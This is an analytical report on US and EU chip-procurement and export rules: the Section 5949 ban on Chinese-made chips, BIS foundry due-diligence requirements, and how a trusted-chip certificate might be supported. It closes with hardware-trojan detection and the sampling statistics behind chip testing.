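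Some chip designers must also tell customers outside the government when a product contains a covered chip. This duty applies to federal contractors and subcontractors that buy from SMIC, or from a company designated later, and whose designs derive from US technology. They could give this notice on a website or in a sales contract. A designer that fails to make the required report to the government must pay for any rework and cannot charge the cost to a federal contract.

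Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China* (2026) says the disclosures to private customers could have a broad effect on the market. The companies making them would be those best placed to know who made the chips.

### Exceptions and waivers

The proposed rule has no exception for small purchases, but it does exempt:

- equipment from before 23 December 2027, which agencies can keep and repair, even with spare parts that contain covered chips;
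- commercial products with no available alternative, until 23 December 2028;
- chips from a company that the government designates after it has awarded the contract, unless the parties change the contract to include them;
- commercial services other than information technology and telecommunications, such as hotel rooms;
- electronic services that are incidental to the contract, such as the contractor's payroll.

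A cloud company could therefore keep using servers it bought before the deadline for agency work, even if they contain CXMT memory. Any servers it bought after the deadline would have to comply.

The head of an agency can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time. The agency must find that no compliant product is available when needed at US market prices, or at a price that is not prohibitive, and that the waiver is unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy can grant waivers on national security grounds. Congress must receive a justification for each waiver within 30 days.

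### How a blacklist gains a positive register

The Commerce Department will run a website listing the companies designated under the act. It is also considering a second website listing organisations that have certified that their products contain no covered semiconductors. A contractor could rely on an entry on the second site without asking further questions, unless it found a discrepancy or had reason to doubt the entry.

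| | List of designated companies | Register of certified organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for an entry | A decision by the Secretary of Defense or Commerce | The organisation's own certificate |
| What a buyer learns | Which companies' chips to avoid | Which suppliers vouch for their products |
| If a company is missing | Its products may still contain a covered chip | The buyer has to inquire elsewhere |
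| Status in the proposal | Planned | Under consideration |

The second list would supply information missing from the first. A buyer cannot learn from a blacklist who made the chip in a particular laptop. To certify the laptop, the buyer needs a statement from somebody who knows, and many other buyers need the same statement. A company that sells memory modules to 500 federal contractors may have to answer the same question 500 times, but with a register it could answer once.

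If the module maker's entry were wrong, all 500 contractors relying on it could give the government a false certificate in good faith. The proposal does not mention any audit, product test or renewal date for entries. Entries could also become outdated when the government designates another company. If it added Hua Hong, for example, every organisation on the register would have to check its products again.

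The proposed wording covers organisations rather than individual products, so a company that uses SMIC only for products it sells in China could not truthfully certify everything it makes, even if everything it sells in the United States complied. Commerce could solve this by accepting entries for particular products.

An entry would vouch only for the absence of chips from listed companies, so a wider certificate would need other evidence.

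### What companies know about their chips

The best available figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which the Commerce Department published in December 2024. The bureau sent out its survey in January 2024 and received data from 97 companies that put chips into their products, in industries such as cars, defence, medical devices and consumer goods. Together, these companies had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used more than a sixth of the world's chips by value.

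About 44 per cent of respondents could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China. Another 38 per cent said some did, and only 17 per cent could say none did.

Companies that knew who had designed a chip often did not know who had fabricated it, and often nothing visible on the chip indicates the fabricator. Nearly all of the chips that respondents traced to Chinese foundries came from American or European designers, so a Western brand on the package is little help in identifying the foundry. Trade secrecy and purchases through distributors made identification harder. Among defence products that contained or probably contained chips from Chinese foundries, respondents could identify the foundry for only 23 per cent.

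A part number may not show who made a chip either. The bureau also surveyed 22 chip suppliers and found that 41 per cent of their Chinese-made chips were fabricated at other foundries as well. If the California designer used both SMIC and the foundry in Taiwan for its power-control chip, the two versions could have the same part number. Only a lot code or die identifier would then tell them apart.

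Chinese foundries made only about 2.8 per cent of the chips in the respondents' products, but those chips were widely spread. If each chip had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of coming from a Chinese foundry, the chance that a product with 100 chips contained at least one would be

1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94, or about 94 per cent.

Real products vary more than this, because some companies use many such chips and others use none. The bureau itself estimates that 66 per cent of the products, by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one such chip.

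These figures are only a rough guide to who could comply with Section 5949. The survey covered all Chinese-owned foundries, including Hua Hong, so some of the 38 per cent may have no covered chips. But it focused on foundries that make older types of chips for other companies, and probably missed much of the memory that CXMT and YMTC sell under their own names. The companies reported their own data, and three large ones accounted for 80 per cent of the estimated Chinese-made chips.

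The survey is also nearly three years old, and companies may have learned more since then because the Council's proposed duty to certify gave them more reason to ask. In its 2026 proposal, the Council still describes a lack of visibility into the chip supply chain but gives no newer measurement.

### The government's cost estimate

The Council estimates that the rule will cost companies and the government $530 million in its first year and $1.86 billion over ten years, before discounting. After the first year, the annual cost falls to about $150 million.

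| First-year cost | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $194 million | 550,000 registered companies at $352 each |
| Replacing and redesigning products | $152 million | 2,295 companies replace products at $50,000 each; 115 redesign them at $325,000 each |
| Reasonable inquiries | $139 million | 45,900 contractors and 229,500 subcontractors |
| Disclosures and reports | $9 million | A few thousand companies find covered chips |
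| Government costs | $41 million | Mostly staff training |

These items add up to slightly more than the published total. By these estimates, the Council expects companies to spend more on reading the rule than on finding out who made their chips. It allows an average of 12 hours for a contractor's inquiry. That may be plenty for a small firm that resells one kind of printer, but a server maker with 200 different chips would have less than four minutes for each.

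The $115 million estimate for replacements looks low and does not follow from the published assumptions. The Council says that 5 per cent of the contractors and subcontractors making inquiries may need to disclose covered chips, and puts this at 2,295 companies, but that is 5 per cent of the contractors alone. Five per cent of both groups would be 13,770 companies, and at $50,000 per company their replacements would cost about $690 million. The true figure may be lower than that because many subcontractors supply only one small part.

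The 5 per cent figure is uncertain because the Council admits it has limited information on how many products will need changes. It is far below the 38 per cent in the Commerce survey, although that survey covered more foundries and mostly large manufacturers. The published breakdown also has no separate item for higher chip prices.

### What industry objects to

In 2024, eighteen respondents commented on an early outline of the rule. Some warned the Council not to go further than Congress had required, and some wanted contracting officers to decide when the ban should apply. Respondents also asked for lower compliance costs and protection for business secrets. In response, the Council added the extra year for commercial products that have no alternative and the exception for most commercial services.

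PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, says the proposal is still too broad. It also argues that domestic chip production is growing too slowly to meet the deadline and that volatile component markets could make it hard to switch suppliers. It wants a clearer standard for a reasonable inquiry, a more workable reporting deadline and more protection for small businesses. The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that some companies may have to redesign their products.

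The Commerce survey partly supports the supply argument. Suppliers said no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips they had made at Chinese foundries. An extra year may not be enough if a company has to find a new foundry, adapt the design and test the result. But most products contain few chips from Chinese foundries, so many companies should be able to comply by replacing a handful of parts.

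The request for a clearer inquiry standard also seems reasonable. The proposal lets a contractor rely on a certificate unless the contractor has "reason to doubt" it, but does not explain what counts as a reason. For example, if a supplier certifies a chip whose designer is known to use SMIC for other products, a cautious contractor would ask again, while another might accept the certificate and believe it had complied.

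Other critics want stricter checks. The Box Commons, a little-known group, objects in its *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026) that nobody would independently verify the origin of graphics processors and other AI chips. The same is true of every chip under the rule. In an AI server, the origin of the cheaper parts around the processor may be harder to certify, because American chip companies use Chinese foundries disproportionately for analogue chips and simple components such as diodes.

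### Pressure for wider bans

Some members of Congress want to extend the restrictions to private buyers. In July 2026 the chair of the House committee on China urged the Trump administration to stop American companies from buying memory chips from CXMT and YMTC, so that AI infrastructure would not depend on Chinese parts, according to TechNews' *美國會議員籲川普政府，禁止美企採購中國記憶體晶片* (2026). TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026) reported in June that both companies and SMIC are on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. A ban on private purchases would give many more companies a reason to consult a register of certified suppliers.

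A defence bill that the House passed on 22 July would stop the Pentagon from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips manufactured in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Silicon carbide is used in chips that handle high power. To comply, a supplier would need to know which country the chip was made in, and a certificate that no listed company made it would not establish that.

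## How do export rules decide which chip designers and packagers to trust?

US export rules make foundries and packaging companies presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Under a January 2025 rule, they could overcome this presumption if the US government trusted the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packager attested that the chip had too few transistors to be one. Since 19 November 2026, such attestations no longer help designers from China, Singapore and some other countries.

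While Section 5949 requires a buyer to find out who made a chip, the export rules require the manufacturer to find out who the chip is really for, which proved difficult in 2024.

### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

Since 2020, US rules have stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government. TSMC reportedly matched the die to one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

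In a teardown, a laboratory removes the package, photographs the die under a microscope and measures features such as the spacing of its transistors. Foundries build these features differently, so engineers can tell which foundry made the die and with which process. But a teardown does not reveal who ordered the die. It took TSMC's own records to identify Sophgo as the customer, and neither kind of evidence shows how the die Sophgo ordered ended up in Huawei's processor.

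TSMC's paperwork may have listed the correct customer and delivery address but missed the company that ended up with the dies. Opening one processor also cannot show how many dies got through, but CSIS, citing government sources, later put the number at more than two million.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its export-control Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the foundry due diligence rule the same month. The bureau's published reasons describe the same problem without mentioning Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It adds that the risk of a designer misrepresenting its chips "is not hypothetical".

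A year after the first teardown, TechInsights found TSMC dies in a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C. Within days, on 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, which bars people and organisations in China from doing business with the firm or giving it data. The Chinese commerce ministry's accusations were general, but the timing suggests a link to the teardown. The listing probably hinders TechInsights less than China's 2026 measures hinder factory auditors, because a teardown needs only a processor, which the firm may be able to buy abroad. Processors sold only in China would be harder to get.

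### Which chips the rule covers

The rule covers logic chips, which process data, if the foundry makes them with 16/14-nanometre or newer technology. It also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. The power-control chip from the earlier examples would almost certainly fall outside the rule, because designers usually choose much older technology for such chips.

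A foundry or packager that exports a covered chip must presume that the chip is designed or marketed for data centres and belongs to export category 3A090.a, which is for chips above certain levels of computing performance. Unless the company overcomes this presumption, it must follow all the rules for that category and get a licence to send the chip to China.

Under guidance from October 2023, foundries already had to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the restricted performance levels. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and pay another company to combine several of them in one package. Foundries could do little to check, because their contracts might forbid them to analyse a customer's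 design, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file.

The bureau therefore chose two measures that manufacturers can verify: the generation of technology and the number of transistors. The number is an estimate:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit into 1 mm² × area of the die in mm²

If a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 250 mm² die counts as having 22.5 billion, and a package with two of these dies counts as having 45 billion. Because the formula depends only on the process and the area, the designer cannot reduce the figure by understating what is on the die, but the formula also overstates the count for a die with a lot of empty space.

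### Who can vouch for a chip

The January 2025 rule let four kinds of company vouch for a chip:

| Who vouches | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | US agencies have vetted the company and put it on a list |
| Authorised designer | Its headquarters are in Taiwan or certain countries that mostly belong to export-control agreements; it is not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and has no ultimate parent there; it gives the foundry information to pass on to the government |
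| Foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests to the transistor count |
| Approved packager | US agencies have vetted it; it packages the chip and attests to the transistor count |

An attestation works if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. In the example above, the package with one die would pass, but the package with two would exceed even the highest limit.

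The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of 24 approved packagers included Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. A committee of several agencies decides who joins. It considers a company's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion. It also considers whether officials should visit the company before approving it. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot join either list, whatever its record. BIS reasons that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

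For authorised designers, the foundry must report every quarter which covered chips it sold and how many. It also submits a vetting form with questions about the customer, such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether somebody seems to be paying too much. If the foundry cannot explain a yes answer, it must investigate before going ahead.

The bureau gave this work to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few deal with many designers and packagers. Conflict minerals auditors focus on smelters for the same reason.

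Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. The bureau needed more time to process applications, and it expected the extension to produce about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. After that date, only designers that have applied can be authorised, and the status lasts for 180 days from the application. A start-up in Munich that applies on 31 December and receives no decision would lose its status at the end of June 2027, though it could still rely on an approved packager's attestation.

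The 2025 rule would have made the Huawei case harder to repeat. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chips. To overcome the presumption, TSMC would have had to package the dies itself or send them to an approved packager, rather than let bare dies go to a packager working for Huawei. But Sophgo could still have resold finished chips, because a transistor count does not show where a chip will go.

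### What changed in November 2026

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent AI computing power in foreign data centres. It also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also removes some of the ways to overcome the foundry presumption when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

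According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the routes still open to a chip designer depend on where it is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. In the South Korean trade press, 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports that attestations by foundries and approved packagers no longer count for designers from three groups of countries that include China and Russia, or for designers in the five newly added countries.

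These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised. Chinese companies cannot be either, so their suppliers need a licence. A Singaporean designer can apply for approval but cannot be authorised in the meantime, because Singapore is not in a qualifying country group.

### A television chip from Shanghai

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a chip for televisions. TSMC fabricates it with 16-nanometre technology, and ASE, an approved packager, packages it in Taiwan. The die measures 100 mm² and the process can fit about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, so the chip counts as having 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the limit. It has no HBM.

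Before 19 November, TSMC would have had to presume that this was an AI chip for data centres. ASE would then have counted one die in the package and attested that the chip had 3 billion transistors. That would have overcome the presumption, and the chip could have gone to Shanghai without a licence unless another export rule applied, such as a ban on that customer.

Since then, ASE can make the same truthful statement about the same chip, but it no longer has any legal effect. TSMC and ASE must treat the television chip as a data-centre AI chip and get a licence. The outcome would be different for designers in other countries:

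| Home of the unapproved designer and its parent | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | ASE's attestation is enough | Licence needed |
| Singapore | ASE's attestation is enough | Licence needed to ship to Singapore, unless the US approves the designer |
| Munich | The designer can be authorised, or ASE can attest | No change |

The presumption is especially far-fetched for 16-nanometre chips. Current lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm², which would hold only about 26 billion transistors at 16 nanometres. A single die therefore could not reach 30 billion transistors, the limit below which BIS itself called it "very unlikely" that a chip was an advanced AI chip. A package of several such dies could exceed the limit, but the packager would know how many dies it had put in.

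The Shanghai company could redesign its chip for 28-nanometre technology with flat transistors, which the rule does not cover. It could also move production to SMIC in China, but Section 5949, once in force, would then bar US agencies from buying any television with the chip in it. The export rule could push designers towards SMIC and so give federal contractors more chips to search for and remove.

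TSMC reacted within days. It will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers get US licences, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This would leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre technology. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules where they apply.

### The case for the change, and the objections

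The government's best argument is that a buyer can split a powerful processor into smaller ones. Two packages with 29 billion transistors each would both pass, and the buyer could connect them on a circuit board. 이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese-owned shell companies in South-East Asia from doing this through foundries in South Korea and Taiwan. A packager sees only the chips it receives, whereas officials reviewing a licence application may have intelligence about who owns the designer. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of such companies.

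Critics object mainly to how many ordinary products the change affects. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the technology is a decade old and that the restrictions threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. The objection is convincing for small chips like the one in the example. A lower limit for the affected designers, say 5 billion transistors, would allow most of those chips, and splitting an AI processor into pieces that small would be much less practical.

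Packagers also lose some of the value of being approved, because even an honest packager's word no longer helps a customer from one of the affected countries. Six of the 24 companies on the original list are South Korean, and mainly small designers without approved status relied on them. 이 reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packagers will suffer.

Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with US authorities.

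The industry had asked for clearer instructions before 2025, and BIS presented the original foundry rule as a response. SIA (2025) still sent the bureau comments and questions about specific parts of the rule. The November rule is already in force but is also open for comment until 19 January 2027.

### How this differs from the Xinjiang presumption

Like the US ban on goods from Xinjiang, the foundry rule spares officials from having to prove their suspicion in each case. But the two presumptions apply to different things, and companies overcome them with different evidence:

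| | Xinjiang import ban | Foundry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed against | Goods linked to the region or a listed company | Every advanced logic chip that a foundry or packager exports |
| Who can vouch | Nobody's word is enough; the importer needs records | Approved and authorised designers; for some customers, also the foundry or an approved packager |
| Evidence | Proof of origin, or clear and convincing evidence of no forced labour | The designer's status, or an attestation about transistors |
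| Physical check | Sometimes an isotope test | The manufacturer knows the process, the die area and the number of dies |

For companies that the US government trusts, the foundry rule is much easier to satisfy than the forced-labour import ban. Nvidia can overcome the foundry rule's presumption without proving anything about an individual chip, while even the most reputable importer must account for each shipment that customs officers stop. For the Shanghai designer, the foundry rule is now the stricter one, because no evidence about the television chip would overcome the presumption, whereas an importer can in principle get its goods released with good evidence about them.

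The foundry rule does not require anyone to open a finished chip or measure its speed. But a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made physical testing a condition of exporting certain AI chips to China. An independent laboratory had to check the chips' performance before they left the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, no company headquartered in China could control the laboratory, and the laboratory could choose its own sample from each batch.

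Sampling works well for testing performance, because chips of the same design usually perform alike. It is much less reliable for finding a few dies from the wrong source, and a teardown destroys the chip. If 20 processors in a batch of 1,000 contain such a die and a laboratory opens 10 at random, it has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it would have to destroy about 140 processors.

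## What would a certificate that a chip is trusted have to show?

People call a chip "trusted" for at least six reasons, and each needs its own evidence. Records of origin can support claims about who made a chip and under what conditions, but they cannot show that its circuits are harmless or that it can withstand an attack. Existing schemes mostly certify suppliers or designs, and they do not show that anyone has looked inside the particular chip a buyer received.

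### Six meanings of "trusted"

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Do origin records help? |
|---|---|---|
| Made without forced labour | Material records back to the quartz, plus evidence about the workers | Yes, but they show where people worked, not whether they could leave |
| Made by known parties | Foundry, packaging and sales records that match the chip | Yes, they are the main evidence |
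| Genuine, not counterfeit | An identity check against the maker's records, inspection and electrical tests | Yes, if the chain of custody is unbroken |
| Unaltered | Comparison of the silicon with the approved design | Partly, by showing who had the chance to alter it |
| Free of hidden functions | Review of the design, including parts bought from other companies | Very little |
| Resistant to attack | Laboratory attacks on chips of the same design | Only to show that the buyer received the tested version |

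Suppose the Californian designer of the power-control chip buys a ready-made communications circuit from another company and adds it to the design. If that circuit has a secret command that cuts the power, the foundry in Taiwan will reproduce the command in every chip, even though the chips are genuine and match the approved design. If somebody at the foundry adds the command instead, the chips will differ from the approved design, which doesn't contain it.

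A chip with no hidden functions may still be easy to attack. For example, a thief might be able to work out its secret key by measuring how much power it draws.

Where a chip is made does not prove any of this. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024), a think tank, warns that making chips in America will not by itself keep defects, malware or spyware out of them.

### The Pentagon's accredited suppliers

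The US Defense Department has traditionally relied on vetting suppliers. When it needs a chip custom-made for military use, it must normally buy from a supplier accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity, one of its agencies. An accredited supplier must maintain a chain of custody and protect the chips from tampering and reverse engineering.

Accreditation covers particular activities, such as design, fabrication, packaging or testing, so a foundry's accreditation does not extend to the company that packages its dies. Several years ago, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, counted 72 accredited suppliers, 22 of which could provide full foundry services.

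This system gives the department considerable control over a small part of the industry. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that it had limited the department's choice of partners. The system also does little for the ordinary commercial chips in military equipment.

### From vetting suppliers to measuring chips

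The U.S. Defense Department (2019) argued for "zero trust" rather than trying to wall off a perfectly secure supply chain. Zero trust means not assuming that people or equipment are safe just because they are inside the wall. The department pointed to computer networks, where companies had spent heavily on outer defences and left everything inside vulnerable.

For chips, this led to an approach called quantifiable assurance. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, engineers collect and analyse data from every step of design and production. Commercial chip companies already do this to control quality and protect their designs. For instance, engineers would investigate an unexplained change in the current that dies draw.

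The approach would let the department use commercial foundries, but much of the data comes from the foundry. A foundry hiding a change might also falsify its measurements, so somebody would have to check them independently.

By May 2022, the Pentagon's planned move away from the trusted foundry model was far enough along for its inspector general to examine the preparations in *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). According to MilitarySpot, a panel of 27 experts later found that both accredited foundries and quantifiable assurance can reduce the risks of the commercial supply chain.

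The department now combines the two. On 25 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on protecting custom chips. Rambus, which sells chip security technology, explains that military programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If those suppliers do not cover the whole process, the programme should carry out extra checks on the rest.

The NSA defines hardware assurance as the level of confidence that a device has no unexpected characteristics or behaviour caused by an adversary, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DoD’s Customizable Microelectronics*. Assurance has three levels, based on the harm a failure could do. The lowest applies when a failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential ones intact, and the highest when it could cause "exceptionally grave harm". The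 same chip could therefore require much more evidence when used in a missile than in a warehouse scanner.

Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, reports that the August guidance covers only the lowest level and is the first of three planned reports. An accompanying catalogue lists 18 categories of ways an adversary could compromise a chip. These include design software and circuits bought from other companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

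The guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. Rambus notes that modules with several dies, three-dimensional packages and the software that runs on the chip are outside its main scope. Many AI processors therefore fall outside that main scope.

### The standard that Section 224 ordered

Section 224 of the defence act for fiscal 2020 was more ambitious because it also covers commercial chips. It required the Pentagon to set supply chain and operational security standards by January 2021 and, by January 2023, to buy only microelectronics that met them. The section's text, U.S. Congress' *Requiring Defense Microelectronics Products and Services Meet Trusted Supply Chain*, lists protection against intellectual property theft among its aims.

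*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 Includes New Acquisition Programs*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists what the standards must address, including where a company makes its chips, who owns the company, who works there, who has access during manufacturing and how reliable the supply chain is. Most of these concern provenance, so a supplier could meet such a standard without anyone examining a chip.

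The Pentagon missed the first deadline. NDIA's *Brief on Section 224 Efforts* (2022), an announcement by a defence industry association, shows that officials were still working on drafts in August 2022. It is unclear whether they have since finished. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which has worked on the problem since the act, points out that the chips in commercial off-the-shelf products are even harder to be sure of.

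### Common Criteria and its European version

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The maker first writes a "security target", which describes the threats and the product's defences. An approved laboratory studies the design, tests the product and tries to break in. If the product passes, a certification body issues a certificate for that version.

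The seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. The certificate covers only what the maker put in the security target. Evaluations have no standard price, since the work depends on the product and the level.

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports often use the scheme. Evaluators also inspect the sites where the companies design and make these chips, so the certificate draws on some evidence of provenance. But it does not cover forced labour, and a laboratory tests samples of the design, not every chip the maker later sells.

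The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and certificates last at most five years.

Even a demanding evaluation can miss a weakness. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could extract a secret key by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. Evaluators had missed the flaw for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of attack testing. A provenance record would not have revealed it either, because the chips were genuine and the flaw was unintentional.

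### Secure processors under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones during a support period.

How much outside checking a chip needs depends on its category:

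| Type of chip | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chip covered by the act | Its maker |
| Processor, microcontroller or custom chip with security functions | Its maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an outside body |
| Tamper-resistant processor or microcontroller | An outside body, or a suitable EU certificate |
| Smart card or secure element (a small chip that guards keys) | As for tamper-resistant chips, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

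The act also requires a company to exercise due diligence when it builds other companies' components into its product. This duty covers only cybersecurity, so the company does not have to find out who mined the quartz.

### Trusted chips in the EU Chips Act

The European Union came closest to proposing a general trusted-chip certificate in its Chips Act of 2023. The recitals call for common standards for "green, trusted and secure chips" and for reference certification procedures. They also ask the Commission to identify the sectors and products that need certified chips. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves, and these do not define "trusted".

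The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would repeal the 2023 act and focus more on demand. Companies and other interested groups had complained about weak demand and fragmented public purchasing, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

Under the proposal, public buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders for a "security of supply declaration". It would outline which companies supply the chips in a product and explain how the bidder would cope if one of them stopped delivering. It would also state what proportion of the suppliers are "domestic", and national authorities would compile verified lists of domestic suppliers.

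"Domestic" here includes companies from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, so most American, Japanese and Taiwanese chip makers should qualify. The declaration could influence a purchase but not decide it. If supply risks persisted, the Commission could make the declaration compulsory for particular equipment, although buyers could avoid the resulting requirements where the extra cost was disproportionate.

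The declaration would help show who made a chip, but the proposal explicitly leaves cybersecurity risks to other laws. A chip from a reliable supplier could still have a hidden function. The Parliament and the Council must both agree to the text, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

### How to hide a change in a circuit

Engineers call a malicious hidden circuit a hardware trojan. It usually has a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which might leak a key, give an attacker control or make the chip fail.

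Ordinary tests check that a chip does what it should, so they rarely activate a malicious circuit hidden in it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

The change can also be tiny. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a trojan called A2, which uses a small capacitor as its trigger. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches, then loses it through leakage. A malicious program can switch the wire fast enough to fill the capacitor before the charge leaks away. This flips a bit that gives the program full control of the processor. Normal programs are very unlikely to do this by accident.

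### How well laboratories find such changes

A laboratory can compare a chip's power use, timing or emissions with those of a chip known to be clean. But if someone altered the masks, the patterns from which the foundry prints every wafer, there may be no clean chip for comparison. The laboratory can instead photograph the circuits and compare them with the design files. This destroys the chip, and most buyers would need the designer's help because designers rarely share those files.

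In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the second method on four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. After the foundry had made the chips, one team made 40 small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the silicon. The other team photographed the silicon with an electron microscope and looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

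They found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5 per cent, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Because the test included only 40 changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 98 per cent. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells, roughly one in 3,000. At that rate, a processor with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for engineers to check. The most advanced AI processors also have much finer features than any of the four chips.

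This method cannot find a hidden function that was already in the design, because the silicon matches the design files. Reviewers have to examine the design code instead. Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque (2021) trained a neural network, GNN4TJ, to do this, and it found 97 per cent of the trojans in their tests. They based the tests on a public collection of trojans written by researchers, so the network might miss more of the trojans that an attacker designed to evade it.

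### What a sample can show

Suppose 1 per cent of a large lot is altered, and a laboratory has a perfect test that destroys each chip. If it tests 50 chips at random, the chance that it finds at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or about 39 per cent.

In other words, the laboratory would more often than not pass the lot.

| Chips tested | Chance of finding at least one altered chip |
|---|---|
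| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

If the processors cost $30,000 each, destroying 299 of them would cost nearly $9 million before laboratory fees. A smaller lot needs a slightly smaller sample, but that sample is a much larger share of the lot. In a lot of 1,000 chips with 10 altered, the laboratory would have to destroy about 258 for a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one altered chip.

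Real tests are also imperfect. If the test detects only 90 per cent of altered chips, the laboratory needs 332 chips instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean chips will produce at least one false alarm in 95 per cent of clean lots when 299 chips are sampled. The laboratory would need a second, more reliable test to avoid rejecting nearly every clean lot.

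If the laboratory destroys 295 of the 13,500 power-control chips in lot A, from the earlier example, and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the lot was altered. That result applies to the lot as a whole. The customer receives some of the 13,205 unopened chips, any one of which could still be altered. If an attacker had altered a single chip, meant for one particular server, the laboratory would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

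Sampling works much better against changes to the masks, because these normally affect every wafer. If all the chips have the same change, the laboratory needs to open only one, provided its test can detect the change.

Origin records can show which chips a result covers. In the earlier example, a third of the chips on the distributor's mixed reel came from lot B, so a clean result for lot A does not cover them. A secure device identity could show which chips belong to lot A, but it could not show that nobody altered them before the maker assigned the identity.

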